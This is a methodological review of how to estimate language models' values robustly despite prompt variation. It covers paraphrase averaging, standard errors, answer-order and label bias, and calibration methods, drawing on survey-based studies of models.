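# Methods for robust estimation of language model values across prompt variation

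## What a value estimate is and how prompts move it

A value estimate for a language model is a number, or a distribution of answers, that summarises how the model responds to questions about what is good, important or permissible. Researchers use these estimates to compare models with one another and with human populations, for example to test whether a chatbot answers more like Americans or Indonesians. The method comes from social science. Researchers give the model questions written for people and score its replies. Its main weakness is that a reply can depend on details unrelated to the question, such as whether the answer options are listed in ascending or descending order.

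Many of the questions come from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. One question is "How important is religion in your life?" The respondent can answer very important, rather important, not very important, or not at all important.

An *item* is a question like this one, regardless of its exact wording. A *prompt variant* is one way of presenting the item that should not change the answer. "How much does religion matter in your life?" is a variant, and so is the original question with "not at all important" at the top of the list. A *question format* is the kind of answer the researcher asks for. The survey uses a rating scale here, but a researcher could also force a choice between religion and work, or ask for a paragraph of free text. An *instrument* is the combination of question format, prompt wording and scoring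 rule.

Researchers can misjudge whether a rewording leaves the answer unchanged. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models. In an earlier run, they asked about "the role of God" because one model tended to refuse the survey's own phrase, "How important is God". That question was the noisiest of the ten. When they restored the original wording, it dropped to sixth, and a question about abortion became the noisiest.

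### The target quantity

Before asking how good an estimate is, one has to say what it is an estimate of. Score the four religion answers 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For a named model at named settings, the target is

> θ = average over items *i* of [ average over prompt variants *v* of E(score of the answer to variant *v* of item *i*) ]

where E stands for the expected value, the average score over unlimited repeats of the same prompt. With one item and two variants whose expected scores are 0.9 and 0.5, θ is 0.7. The sets of items and variants belong to the definition. The religion item averaged over paraphrases is one quantity, and the same item averaged over paraphrases and reversed option lists is another. Neither requires the model to "have" a value in any deeper sense.

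The settings used to generate an answer matter as much as the prompt's wording. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and varied how they produced an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next piece of text, while sampling draws at random from the probable ones. For a Mistral 7B model that reasoned before answering, the mean squared difference from American respondents was 0.022 with sampling, which is about the difference between two Western countries. With greedy decoding it was 0.188, nearly three times the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069).

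A definition also needs a rule for refusals, because a refusal has no score. Nguyen and Ahmad tried thirty system prompts (standing instructions that precede the question), and Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all of them. They excluded both questions for that model, because treating the refusals as identical answers would have made it look perfectly stable.

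### Random and systematic error

Any actual measurement misses θ by some amount, and it helps to split the miss into two parts:

> measured score = θ + *b* + *e*

Here *e* is random error, which varies around zero from one draw of prompts to the next, and *b* is systematic error, which shifts every measurement in the same direction. Suppose a model's score on the religion item has a standard deviation of 0.2 across paraphrases. The average over 25 independently chosen paraphrases then has a standard error of 0.2/√25 = 0.04, and more paraphrases reduce it further. Suppose the model also has a slot preference, a tendency to choose an option because of its position or label rather than its content, and all 25 prompts put "very important" first. If that raises the score by 0.15, the average will still be 0.15 too high with 2,500 paraphrases that keep the same order.

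Whether a prompt effect counts as random depends on what the researcher varies. A model's preference for a particular answer slot biases the estimate if the options stay in a fixed order, but randomizing the order turns that preference into scatter, which averaging reduces.

The wording of the item, which researchers most naturally vary, is often not the biggest source of movement in the answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols, and crossed them all to make 625 prompts per item and persona. On the main questionnaire, two supposedly equivalent prompts typically gave answers half a step to a full step apart on a five-point scale. In most models, the instruction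 and the symbols (1–5, A–E, I–V) moved the answers further than rewording the item did. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to values or to frontier systems, since the study used small models and personality items. But a researcher who averages over fifty paraphrases of an item under one fixed instruction may well be reducing the smaller source of variation and leaving the larger one untouched.

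### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far repeating a measurement with new prompt variants or items would give the same result. *Validity* is how far the estimate reflects the value it is named after, including whether it predicts behaviour. Random error lowers reliability, but systematic error can leave it unchanged. For example, if a model always picks the first option and a question about religion always lists "very important" first, the model will be scored as devout every time.

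Nguyen and Ahmad offer a rough check on reliability. For each model and item they add the standard deviation across random seeds to the standard deviation across thirty system prompts, then divide by the standard deviation between models. A ratio above 1 means that a single asking cannot reliably tell the model from the average of the group. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and item, with a median of 0.87. That is a bad result for anyone who asks once. It is less bad for someone who averages, since the mean of thirty prompts is much steadier than any one of them. (Later work splits the noise more finely into variance components, the parts due to items, wording and resampling.)

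Passing such a check does not show that a value estimate is valid, as Nguyen and Ahmad stress. Four of their models, including GPT-4o, gave the maximum score of 10 every time they were asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. Repeating the survey question cannot show whether that score has any bearing on how those models write about gay characters or advise gay users.

### Evidence that answers are unstable

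*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind cultural surveys of language models: that the answers are stable, that alignment with a culture on some dimensions extends to others, and that prompting can steer a model toward a given culture. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which newer models have since replaced.

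To test stability, they took 180 questions with four-point scales from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines World Values Survey and Pew questions with answers from people in many countries. The religion question is their example. They reversed the direction of the options and, separately, asked for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their sample, which was 0.114.

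They also looked for values that a model reveals without being asked directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the five models rated the results. The effect of changing the prompt varied widely. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted preferences by 0.770 on long-term versus short-term orientation but by only 0.015 on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Changing the number of points on the scale never shifted them by more than 0.088.

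The extrapolation test is weaker evidence against the models. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the dimensions. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. This happened with human survey data as well as with models role-playing the countries, so the result reflects the cultural dimensions at least as much as the language models.

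To test steering, they asked models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from those of human populations as the populations' answers were from each other, or 1.94 times with a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions. Pooling many respondents into national figures probably explains part of this gap, because it draws countries closer together. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) tested ten models on 63 items in eleven languages and reached a milder conclusion. Naming a culture in the prompt moved answers toward that culture more than switching language did, but no prompt overcame a shared default close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

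Earlier work had reported that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no middle option. When they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison. It is hard to call the two scales prompt variants of one item, since the four-point scale rules out the answer that the model gives on the five-point scale.

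### Evidence that answers are consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, came to a much more favourable view. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and defined four kinds of consistency:

- *paraphrase*: the same answer to rewordings of one question;
- *topic*: the same stance on related questions, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal;
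- *use-case*: the same stance in a multiple-choice answer and in open-ended text;
- *multilingual*: the same answer in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

Their measure compares answer distributions, the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. It averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric distance between distributions) of each distribution from the centre of the set. A score of zero means the answers are identical. With two options, a model that switches completely from one answer to the other scores about 0.46.

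Large models were relatively consistent. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 for topic inconsistency on controversial American topics, against 0.29 for human participants. However, people gave yes-or-no answers while models supplied probabilities, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably overstates human inconsistency.

Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and about 0 on women's rights. Its chat version was roughly 60% more inconsistent within topics than the base model, the version before fine-tuning. Most models were also less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice.

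The study covered models that are now old: Llama 2 and 3, Command R, Yi, a Japanese model from Stability AI and GPT-4o. More recent evidence on paraphrase is consistent with its findings but limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five newer model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same moral verdict to both paraphrases in 9 or 10 of 10 pairs. With ten pairs, the uncertainty is around 20 percentage points either way.

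### How both can hold

The two groups mostly varied different things. The closest to a newer replication is *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, in which Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same questions in four model families. Their consistency score is the share of prompt variants that yield an item's most common answer. The value questions include World Values Survey items, and the factual questions come from standard knowledge tests.

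| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout and spacing | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Testing only the prompt changes in the top two rows would suggest that models have fairly steady values, while testing the one in the bottom row would suggest the opposite. The bottom row needs some caution, though, because Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched substituted labels to the original options, but not how they matched reordered options on value questions. If they compared letters instead of content, a model that kept choosing the same content would look erratic. The low figure on factual questions makes this a real concern, since a model that knows the answer should find it in any position. The order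 of the rows is therefore more reliable than the 0.328 figure.

Moore and colleagues also randomised the order of the answers and excluded models that could not handle multiple choice, many of which were small and had an order bias. Any remaining order effect could only add random variation to their results. Khan and colleagues directly tested the effect of reversing the order, using numbered four-point scales, which leave more room for answers to shift than a choice between yes and no.

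How large a prompt effect looks also depends on the metric. When a four-point scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one step is 0.33, about three times the 0.114 that separates countries, so even a small change in an answer looks large by comparison. A measure of support versus opposition might not register a change from "very important" to "rather important". *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that across eight prompts, 56.3% of World Values Survey questions drew inconsistent answers, yet for 95.5% of them more than half of the answers fell on the same option or its neighbours.

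Topic accounts for some of the remaining variation. Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving and national parks, and Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent within these as within controversial ones. For GPT-4o, the difference was only about 17%. The true differences may be larger, because GPT-4 classified the topics and human annotators often disagreed with it. They judged 77% of its controversial topics to be controversial, but also 46% of its supposedly uncontroversial ones.

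## Averaging over paraphrases

A language model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, so researchers can ask the question in several wordings and average the answers. They write the paraphrases themselves or generate them with a language model, and check that each one keeps the original meaning. They then give each paraphrase to the model being tested, usually several times. Finally, they classify each reply by the answer it expresses, average the results, and report how much the answers varied across paraphrases.

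Take an invented example, in which a model answers five paraphrases of a question about white lies:

| Paraphrase | Share of "yes" replies |
| --- | --- |
| Is it acceptable to tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings? | 0.9 |
| Is it all right to tell a small lie so as not to hurt someone? | 0.8 |
| Can kindness justify a small untruth? | 0.7 |
| Is it acceptable to deceive someone to protect their feelings? | 0.2 |
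| If the truth would hurt someone, is a white lie okay? | 0.9 |

The average is 0.70. On its own, it would hide the fourth paraphrase, which turns a fairly clear yes into a fairly clear no.

### The estimator and its standard error

Suppose there are *K* paraphrases and the model answers each one *M* times. Write *p*ₖ for the share of "yes" replies to paraphrase *k*. Then

> estimate = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_K) / *K*
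>
> standard error = *s* / √*K*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the *K* shares. In the example, the shares differ from 0.70 by 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.5 and 0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.34, so *s* = √(0.34/4) = 0.29 and the standard error is 0.29/√5 = 0.13.

The unit in this calculation is the paraphrase, not the reply. With 100 replies to each paraphrase, a researcher has 500 yes-or-no answers, and the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.02. That would be right if the 500 replies came from 500 different wordings. They came from five, and the variance of the estimate has two parts:

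> variance = (variance between paraphrases)/*K* + (variance between replies to one paraphrase)/(*K* × *M*)

If the five shares are the model's true probabilities, the variance between paraphrases is 0.085 and the variance between replies to the same paraphrase averages 0.142. The standard error is then 0.21 with one reply per paraphrase, 0.14 with ten and 0.13 with a thousand. Reducing it below 0.13 requires new paraphrases, and the number needed depends on the relative size of the two variances.

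An error of 0.13 is large. With only five paraphrases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.06, although a share can't exceed 1. The interval includes 0.5, so we can't conclude from these data that the model leans towards yes.

The formula assumes that the five paraphrases represent a larger set of wordings. If only those five matter, perhaps because they are the prompts used in a product, the choice of wording adds no error, and collecting more replies can make the estimate as precise as needed.

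The same mistake is possible with whole questionnaires. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of twenty models on 225 scenarios. It asked most models each question 30 times at temperature zero, where replies barely vary. Treating a model's 6,750 replies as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so the study computed one average per scenario and used the scenario as the unit of analysis.

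### MoralChoice

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) was the first paper to fully describe the method for moral choices. Its survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 models short scenarios with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or hit them. The other 680 have no clearly better action, such as one in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life.

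They presented each scenario in three templates. One asks the model to answer A or B, another asks it to repeat the action it would take, and the third asks it to answer yes or no to whether it prefers one action to the other. They used each template with the actions in both orders, which gave six "question forms", or prompt variants in the sense used here. They sampled five replies to each form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones. They then matched each reply to an action using rules that checked first for an exact match, then for common variations, and then for matching word stems.

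Their central quantity is the *marginal action likelihood*, the probability that the model picks an action when someone draws the question form at random:

> marginal action likelihood = sum over forms *z* of [ *p*(*z*) × probability of the action under form *z* ]

The weight *p*(*z*) is how often form *z* comes up. Scherrer and colleagues gave all six forms equal weight, but they point out that the analyst has to choose the weights because it is hard to know how typical users would phrase the question. If half of all users asked the white-lie question with the word "deceive", weighting the forms by use would lower the estimate from 0.70 to 0.51.

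The consistency score is one minus the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the answer probabilities under each form of the question and their average over all forms. The score is 1 if every form gives the same probabilities, and 0 if half of the forms always produce one action and the other half always produce the other. A second measure, the average uncertainty within each form, distinguishes a model that is uncertain under each form from one whose answers only vary between forms.

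The white-lie example has a consistency score of 0.77. Scherrer and colleagues set their threshold for a consistent model at 0.6, so a model can count as consistent even if one wording in five reverses its answer.

Their results are dated, since the newest models they tested were GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2. In the clear scenarios, most models chose the commonsense action. Three small OpenAI models looked undecided on average, but only because they answered confidently under each form and then changed their answer when the template or the order of the actions changed. Small models from Google and BigScience were undecided under every form. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models had no clear preference, but seven did, with an average split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models also agreed closely with one another, with correlations of at least 0.75. Scherrer and colleagues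 suspected that training on human preferences had produced this agreement, but did not test it.

MoralChoice has two weaknesses as an example for later work. First, its six forms vary the question but not the scenario text, so averaging over them doesn't correct for a scenario whose wording favours one action. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that three handwritten English templates don't capture the possible variation. Second, if a model gave no valid reply under some form, they entered 0.5 for that form. A model that always chose the same action under three forms and never gave a valid answer under the other three would score 0.75 for that action, which could be misread as mild indecision.

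The estimator is still in use. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adopts the marginal action likelihood, again with equal weights.

### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

Researchers now mostly have a language model write the paraphrases, which makes checking them more important. The most thorough checks come from a neighbouring field, the use of language models as judges of other models' output. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took judge prompts such as "Is the response understandable?" and had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each. They then checked the rewordings in several ways:

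- Human reviewers read them to see whether the task was still the same.
- Three language models rated the similarity of each pair, at 79 to 84% on average.
- A program that turns sentences into vectors gave a mean similarity of 0.93, where 1 is identical.
- The overlap in vocabulary was only 0.38, so the rewordings were not near-copies.
- Annotators rated whether two prompts asked for the same evaluation, and gave an average of 76 out of 100.

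The last two checks are the most informative. A paraphrase that changes only two words can easily score high on similarity in meaning, so a high score means little unless the vocabulary differs. The rating of 76 out of 100 is good but not perfect, even though the prompts had already passed review.

Even paraphrases that pass screening can produce different answers from people. When Subasic and colleagues had ten annotators apply the reworded instructions, their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among language models' answers was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but fell to 0.40 or 0.24 across rewordings, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. Some loss of agreement is therefore normal, but it was much larger for the models than for the people.

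Paraphrases of value questions need a stricter check than paraphrases of judge prompts, because they can keep the task but change the connotation. "Deceive someone" and "tell a white lie" can describe the same act, but only the first sounds like an accusation. For *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) built twenty political role-plays, each in four stages of rising pressure, and had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase them. In one scenario, the model's daughter captains a sports team and feels that a rule is "unfair". Both published paraphrases change this to "unjust", a heavier charge. The original then asks the model to weigh her athletic opportunity against her "social/moral standing". One paraphrase replaces this standing with her "reputation" and the other with her "integrity", and a parent might well give up the daughter's reputation to protect her integrity.

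The two paraphrases are also too alike, since both contain the words "believes the situation is unjust yet hesitates to voice her concerns". A researcher who averages over them counts the same rewording of that sentence twice.

Khetan and Khetan found that the answers became more sensitive to paraphrase as the role-play went on. By the later stages, the spread of scores across paraphrases had grown by about 1.1 points on a 20-point scale. Small differences in early replies may build up over a conversation. But models also took firmer stands under the role-play than when asked directly, which gives scores more room to differ. Chance variation between runs adds to the spread too. Repeated runs of the original wording would show how much of the spread is due to the paraphrases.

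Dropping the "deceive" paraphrase would raise the estimate from 0.70 to 0.825 and make the model look much steadier. A researcher should drop it if it changes the question, but has to decide that from the wording alone, before seeing the answers, because otherwise the check on meaning becomes a way to remove inconsistent answers.

### When the original wording is better

A paraphrase can also do harm by making a question easier to answer. Nguyen and Ahmad first used a reworded question about God, and the item's median noise-to-signal ratio (their reliability check from the previous section) was 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the worst value fell from 7.31 to 3.16. They explain that the rewording had hidden inconsistent refusals by AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-focused model.

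Nguyen and Ahmad compared two wordings of the item, testing each under the same thirty prompts, which varied the tone and persona in the system prompt. They never averaged over wordings of the item, so their result does not show that averaging over paraphrases makes estimates worse.

They also argue that the paraphrase moved the unreliability to another question, since the abortion question then became the noisiest. This seems doubtful because they put each question to the models separately, so the wording of one should not affect the answers to another. The abortion question probably became the noisiest because the question about God had dropped below it.

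Their practical advice is to keep the survey's original wording. This is clearly right when the aim is to compare a model with human respondents, because the humans answered the original question and an average over paraphrases estimates something slightly different. The drawback is that models may have memorised published questionnaires. Didenko and colleagues wrote new scenarios for this reason, even though they cite the drop from 1.45 to 0.95 as a warning against rewording. A reasonable compromise is to include the original among the wordings and report its result separately.

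### Errors that paraphrases share

Averaging only removes errors that differ between paraphrases. If one model writes them all, its habits appear in all of them, as with "unjust" above. The standard error is then too small, because it reflects only how much the paraphrases differ.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two paraphrases, where the error is the difference from the average over all reasonable wordings. The true standard error exceeds the calculated one by a factor of

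> √[ (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ) ]

With five paraphrases and ρ = 0.5, the factor is √(3/0.5) = 2.4, so the white-lie estimate would have a standard error of about 0.32 instead of 0.13. ρ can't be estimated from the five answers alone, because a shared error shifts them all together. The best protection is to collect paraphrases from several generators and some human writers, and to ask for real differences in length and sentence structure.

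Some errors shared by all the paraphrases come from other parts of the prompt, such as a fixed option order or instruction. Using the same templates for every item, as in MoralChoice, creates a similar problem across a questionnaire. A template that favours one kind of answer shifts all the items at once, and a standard error computed from the item averages doesn't reflect that shift.

Extra variants can even shift the estimate. Nguyen and Ahmad asked their questions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, and found that the friendly and combative tones both moved the average model towards more secular and self-expressive values. Averaging over the three tones therefore gives a systematically different answer from using the neutral tone alone. The researcher has to decide which range of tones the estimate should cover.

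Errors in mapping replies to answers can look like sensitivity to wording. Nguyen and Ahmad found a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.14 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with the same prompts and procedure. They suggest that GPT-4o may hedge or restate its numerical answers more often, and that their software then records one opinion as several different answers. They have no direct evidence for this, but a researcher can check by reading a sample of the replies that changed.

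The choice of statistic also affects how bad the disagreement looks. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its reference under 25 of 29 other prompts, but the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes must have been small. For a rating scale, the standard deviation across paraphrases is more useful than a count of changed answers.

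### Averaging or taking the best paraphrase

For tests of knowledge, there is an argument against averaging. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau et al., 2026) studies multiple-choice tests in which the model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. A model may know a fact and still assign a low probability to the test author's wording. The paper's method, ParaEval, generates five paraphrases of every option, scores each option by its most probable version, and picks the option with the highest score. Software removes duplicates and any paraphrase that matches a version of a different option.

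ParaEval was tested on English and Spanish models trained on the same documents, with one set translated from the other. The models should have learned the same information, but their standard scores differed by more than two points. ParaEval cut the gap to under one point.

Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum over paraphrases because they wanted to know whether the model knows the fact under any wording. An average would measure whether it gives the right answer high probability under every wording. The maximum works here because a fact has a correct answer, and one good wording is enough to bring it out. The model could guess right by luck, but the wrong options get the same number of chances.

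A value has no such answer, and the maximum can support opposite conclusions. In the white-lie example, the best paraphrase for "yes" gives 0.9, and the best for "no", which uses the word "deceive", gives 0.8. The model therefore both accepts and rejects white lies by the "in any form" standard. The average of 0.70 describes what someone who asks in an ordinary way can expect, which is usually what a value estimate is for.

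The maximum also depends on how many paraphrases one tries, because an extra paraphrase can raise it but never lower it. Without the "deceive" wording, the highest share of "no" replies is 0.3, and adding that wording raises it to 0.8. The average also changes, from 0.825 to 0.70, but it does not systematically rise or fall as the set grows. Janeiro and colleagues found that uneven paraphrasing had a large effect in their smallest English model. Paraphrasing only the correct answers raised accuracy on a science test by about 8 points, and paraphrasing only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12.

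The extreme across paraphrases is the right statistic for one question about values, which is whether any ordinary wording will get a model to endorse something it should never endorse. That is a search for failures, so its result should not go into a comparison of what models value.

### Picking good wordings in advance

Averaging over five paraphrases takes five times as much compute as using one, so it would help to know beforehand which wording is best. To look for such a wording, Subasic and colleagues correlated the scores from each of their five judge prompts with human ratings on three datasets. One wording came first on two of the datasets and another on the third. The default prompt, which practitioners would normally use, came fourth on two datasets and third on the other.

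However, the best wording beat the default by at most 0.02 in correlation, and when Subasic and colleagues resampled the data, the wordings' ranges of possible ranks overlapped completely. These results are only weak evidence that the default is a bad choice. They are stronger evidence that there is no best wording to find, because the wordings are about equally good overall, though they disagree on individual cases.

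The features of a wording also did not predict how it would affect the answers. Answers to prompts that were closer in meaning did not agree more often (*r* = −0.11), although this test had little chance of finding a relationship because average similarity ranged only from 0.92 to 0.95. Subasic and colleagues also sorted the rewordings by type, such as assigning the model a role or changing the sentence structure. No type consistently led to higher agreement across models.

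Choosing the best wording is harder for values, because a survey of a model's values has no standard comparable to the human ratings that the judge study used to rank wordings. A wording that makes the model agree with people more often does not necessarily measure the model more accurately. A researcher could pick the wording that comes closest to the average over all wordings, but would have to compute that average first.

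The same study casts some doubt on whether a plain average is the best way to combine wordings. Subasic and colleagues got higher correlations with human ratings by accepting a score only if more than half of the wordings produced it. The correlations on the three datasets were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for the average. But this rule gives no score to cases without a majority, which are presumably the hard ones. When they used the average for those cases, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. In a value estimate, the majority rule would also leave out the questions on which the model's values are least settled.

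## Balancing answer order, labels and item direction

Averaging over paraphrases cannot remove a model's preference for a particular answer position if the options stay in the same order. Researchers therefore vary the order so that each option appears equally often in the preferred position. Similarly, they counter a model's tendency to agree with statements by writing half of them for a value and half against it.

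### Position or label

The option marked A is usually also the first on the list, so a model that keeps choosing it may prefer either the letter or the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the two. They gave 20 models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama, three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. They computed the percentage of questions each model got right when the correct answer was in each slot. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of these percentages, which is close to zero for a model without a slot preference.

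Moving the correct answers could change a model's score substantially. Llama 30B scored 53% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with the answers in their original places. It scored 68% when every correct answer was in slot A and 41% when they were all in slot D.

Zheng and colleagues then shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, to break the link between letter and position. In a separate test, they removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, which leaves only the position. GPT-3.5's imbalance on MMLU was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none, so it seems to have preferred certain letters. But for two of the Llama 2 models, removing the letters made the imbalance slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that labels are the main cause and that position effects are real but irregular. Without letters, they scored the open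 models on the probability of each option's whole text, and this change in scoring may account for some of the improvement.

Knowledge tests have correct answers, which limits how far a slot preference can go. The similarity judgments that Brucks and Toubia (2025) studied in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* are closer to value questions in this respect. They showed a model three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. They varied five features of the prompt:

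- which set came second and which third;
- which label came second and which third;
- whether the labels were letters or symbols;
- whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set;
- whether the model had to explain its answer.

Every combination of these gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts, all of which were used for each of 180 triplets. Because labels and positions varied independently, label preference and position preference could be measured separately. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the option listed first 63% of the time and chose B over C 74% of the time. Replacing the letters with symbols nearly removed the label preference but raised the share of first-option choices from 54% to 73%. The most biased prompt was also the most ordinary one, with sets labelled A, B and C and a question about which was closer, and GPT-4 chose B in 92% of these cases.

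Unusual labels are therefore not a safe fix, and neither is telling the model that the order and labels are random. When Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 this, it still chose the first option 64% of the time. Llama 3.1 switched to favouring the second option, whether they said that they had randomised the order or that they had chosen it. Asking for an explanation helped more, reducing GPT-4's first-option choices from 68% to 58%, but a considerable preference remained.

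All of these models are old, and newer ones may lean a different way. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers to each of four slots and found that some models avoided D, rather than favouring A. The results also depend on how researchers read the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, are less affected by reordering than their first-token probabilities suggest. Zheng and colleagues relied on those probabilities for most of their models. Brucks and Toubia read the written answers and still found large effects, so the scoring method can't fully explain them.

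### Ways to move the options

A researcher who only wants to remove the slot preference doesn't need to know whether it comes from position or label. If the labels stay in their usual order and the contents move, every option gets its turn in every slot, and both preferences cancel together. The methods differ mainly in cost and in the access they need:

| Method | Prompts per item with *k* options | Access needed |
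| --- | --- | --- |
| Every possible order | *k*! | text answers |
| Rotation (cyclic permutation) | *k* | text answers |
| Original and reversed order | 2 | text answers |
| One random order per item | 1 | text answers |
| Order and labels crossed, two options | 4 | text answers |
| Calibration on 5% of items | 1 + 0.05(*k* − 1) | token probabilities |

Using every order takes 24 prompts for four options and 120 for five. Rotation takes only four or five prompts. Each new prompt moves the top option to the bottom and the others up one place, so every option appears in each position once. Across the 20 models, rotation reduced the average imbalance on MMLU from about 12 points to about 4.

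Rotation suits unordered options, such as a choice between two actions or four policies. On a rating scale, it produces lists like "rather important, not very important, not at all important, very important", which no survey would use. Reversing the scale keeps it readable but only partly balances position. On a four-point scale, each end option appears first in one version and last in the other, while the middle options stay in the two middle positions. A model that prefers the ends of a list will therefore look more extreme than it is, whichever version is used.

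Giving each item one random order requires no extra runs and works well for an average over many items. In the teaching benchmark, for example, correct answers were already spread fairly evenly over the slots, and scores from a single run came very close to the average over all four placements. But the score for any one item still includes the full effect of the model's slot preference, and the researcher can't tell which answers would have changed with a different order.

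Calibration from token probabilities tries to measure the slot preference once and then subtract it. Zheng and colleagues call their version PriDe. It assumes that

> observed probability of a slot ∝ prior for the slot × probability of the content in it

where the prior is the model's preference for the slot regardless of content. The method has three steps:

1. Take a small sample of items, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
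2. For each slot, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every content has been in every slot once, so the contents contribute equally to each average and the differences reflect the prior.
3. Ask the remaining items once, and divide each slot's probability by its prior.

With four options, this takes 1.15 prompts per item instead of 4. On a science test, it reduced the imbalance by 5.6 points on average, compared with 8.6 for full rotation.

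The drawback is that this method needs answer probabilities, which are not always available. GPT-3.5 did not return them, so Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them from 100 sampled answers per question. Didenko and colleagues point out that commercial services still rarely provide probabilities, and conclude that permutation is the only workable remedy for models that return only text. In their two-option scenarios, permutation doubles the number of queries.

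The method also assumes that the prior carries over from one item to the next. Zheng and colleagues found that it was moderately similar across subjects but changed with the prompt. Llama 30B was biased against C when the prompt contained no worked examples and towards it when there were five. Researchers should therefore re-estimate the prior for each template, and not assume that one estimated on science questions will fit questions about values. Calibration mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and value questions without an obvious answer probably produce more of these.

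### The balanced average and the conflict rate

Suppose a model has to choose between telling a friend the truth and sparing the friend's feelings. It chooses the truth with probability 0.80 when that option comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The plain average is 0.60.

Another way to combine the two is to average their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the truth. These are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. Their average is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62.

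The plain average is the share of truthful choices a user would see if a coin toss decided the order. The log-odds average is PriDe's estimate, which treats the slot preference as a constant multiplier on the odds. Without any slot preference, the odds of a truthful choice would be 1.63. Putting the truthful answer first multiplies them by 2.45, to 4, and putting it second divides them by 2.45, to 0.67.

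The choice of average matters little in this example but can matter a lot when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30 have a plain average of 0.65 and a log-odds average of 0.87. The log-odds average also can't be used when a model gives the same answer in every sample, because the log-odds are then infinite. The plain average is the natural choice for an estimate like θ, which averages scores over prompt variants.

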